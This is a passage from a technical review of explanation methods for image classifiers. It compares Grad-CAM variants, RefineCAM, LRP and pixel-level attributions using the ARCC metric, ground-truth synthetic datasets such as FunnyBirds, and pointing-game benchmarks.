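- one minus complexity, which is higher when the map highlights less.

The table shows the average ARCC on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The first four methods start at the shallowest stage of each network, and the arrows show the change from RefineCAM. The last three work at the pixel level. ConvNeXt-Tiny is the most recent of the three networks.

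| Method | VGG-11 | ResNet-18 | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.37 → 0.51 | 0.47 → 0.65 |
| LayerCAM | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.52 → 0.55 | 0.58 → 0.64 |
| Score-CAM | 0.24 → 0.29 | 0.37 → 0.54 | 0.34 → 0.35 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.42 → 0.37 | 0.51 → 0.44 | 0.39 → 0.36 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Gradient × activation | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

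RefineCAM improved the results of the first three methods and worsened those of Guided Grad-CAM on every network.

Some of the improvement probably comes from how ARCC is calculated. Multiplying numbers between 0 and 1 makes them smaller, which lowers the complexity even if the map is no more accurate. The paper's comparison of the plain product with the geometric mean supports this. The geometric mean is a root of the product, so it ranks the pixels identically and has the same ROAD score. Any difference in ARCC must therefore come from coherency or complexity. On 100 photographs, the product had the higher ARCC for both LayerCAM (0.74 against 0.70) and Grad-CAM++ (0.63 against 0.57).

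RefineCAM also produces the same ranking as Rebuffi and colleagues' product with equal weights. Equal weights improved gradient × activation much less than weights that favoured late layers, so giving the deeper maps more weight might also improve RefineCAM.

### Images with a known answer

The evidence for ARCC comes from artificial images in which the researchers know which pixels can reveal the class. They placed filled and empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books and trained networks to name the shape. All six classes have the same mix of backgrounds, so the background can't be used to identify the class. The networks reached about 99% accuracy. The researchers treated the pixels of the shape as the correct map.

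Of the measures tested, ARCC best matched how close a map was to this correct map, and average drop matched it worst. Average drop also gave a good score to a map that was 0.5 at all but two pixels. These findings are further reason to distrust the results of studies that rely on average drop alone.

Like DiFull, the shapes don't establish which part of an object the network uses. A network might recognise a triangle from one corner, and a faithful map would then highlight only that corner and score lower for leaving out the rest. The RefineCAM results above are for photographs, so they don't show whether its maps match the known shapes more closely.

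FunnyBirds, a dataset of artificial birds, uses the network's own responses to determine how important each part of a bird is. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) describes how researchers change parts such as the beak or wings and record how the prediction responds. A map should score a part higher if changing it affects the prediction more. This tests the map against the network's behaviour, but only for whole parts, and removing one part at a time misses redundancy between parts.

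On FunnyBirds, average drop again agreed least with the reference score, while ARCC and ROAD agreed with it about equally well. ARCC therefore outperformed ROAD only on the dataset that ARCC's inventors built.

*Feature salience* (2026) tests DeconvNet, integrated gradients, two forms of LRP and a SHAP method on images with controlled watermarks and changes in lightness. As a control, it includes an edge filter that ignores the network. It concludes that conspicuous features influence the explanations more than features that are informative for the task. A method's score should be credited to the network only if it beats the edge filter's score. The grid test is partly protected against this problem because all four photographs contain edges, so an edge filter should score near chance.

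### What recent benchmarks confirm

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on ResNet-50 and seven transformer-based networks. In its version of the pointing game, a method scores a hit when its peak attribution lies inside the object's bounding box. The objects are large and central, so even a random point scored about 0.6 on ResNet-50. Eight of eleven methods scored at least 0.92 on that network, so the test can hardly separate good methods.

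They therefore also measured the share of each map's total score that falls within the object's exact outline. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM and VarGrad both reached 0.58, Grad-CAM++ 0.51, SmoothGrad 0.46, and the gradient and gradient × activation both 0.44. A random map gets 0.18. VarGrad matched Grad-CAM even though its map comes from the pixels and Grad-CAM's comes from the last layer. The figure for gradient × activation may be too low because the researchers took absolute values, which counted evidence against the class as evidence for it.

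The pointing game can also favour coarse maps. In *Playing the Network Backward*, KernelSHAP had the highest hit rate, 96%, on the transformer ViT-B/16. The paper attributes this to KernelSHAP giving every pixel in a patch the same score, because a hit requires only one pixel of the brightest patch to lie on the object. When the researchers drew a single pixel from that patch at random, KernelSHAP lost its lead.

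LRP's strong performance at the pixels is better supported. In the same paper, on both VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the gamma rule placed more of its score within the objects' outlines than Grad-CAM did at the last layer, while explaining far more of the network. On VGG-16, the epsilon rule with its large ε did slightly better than the gamma rule, so a large γ isn't always necessary.

The advantage of using one weight per location at early layers also holds on a newer network, ConvNeXt-Tiny. When both maps came from the same layer at the shallowest stage, LayerCAM had a higher ARCC than Grad-CAM++ on ConvNeXt-Tiny, as it did on VGG-11 and ResNet-18.

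It is less clear why the three pixel-level methods did so badly on ConvNeXt-Tiny. Integrated gradients fell from 0.44 on VGG-11 to 0.18, while LayerCAM rose from 0.28 to 0.58. The pixel-level methods may suit this architecture poorly, or its additional layers may make attribution at the pixels harder. Running integrated gradients at LayerCAM's layer would help distinguish these explanations, but none of the newer benchmarks includes this test. Nishankar and colleagues likewise compute Grad-CAM at the last layer and gradients at the pixels. The evidence that integrated gradients and gradient × activation match Grad-CAM at the last layer of a network with a nonlinear head therefore still comes from Rao and colleagues' two VGG networks.
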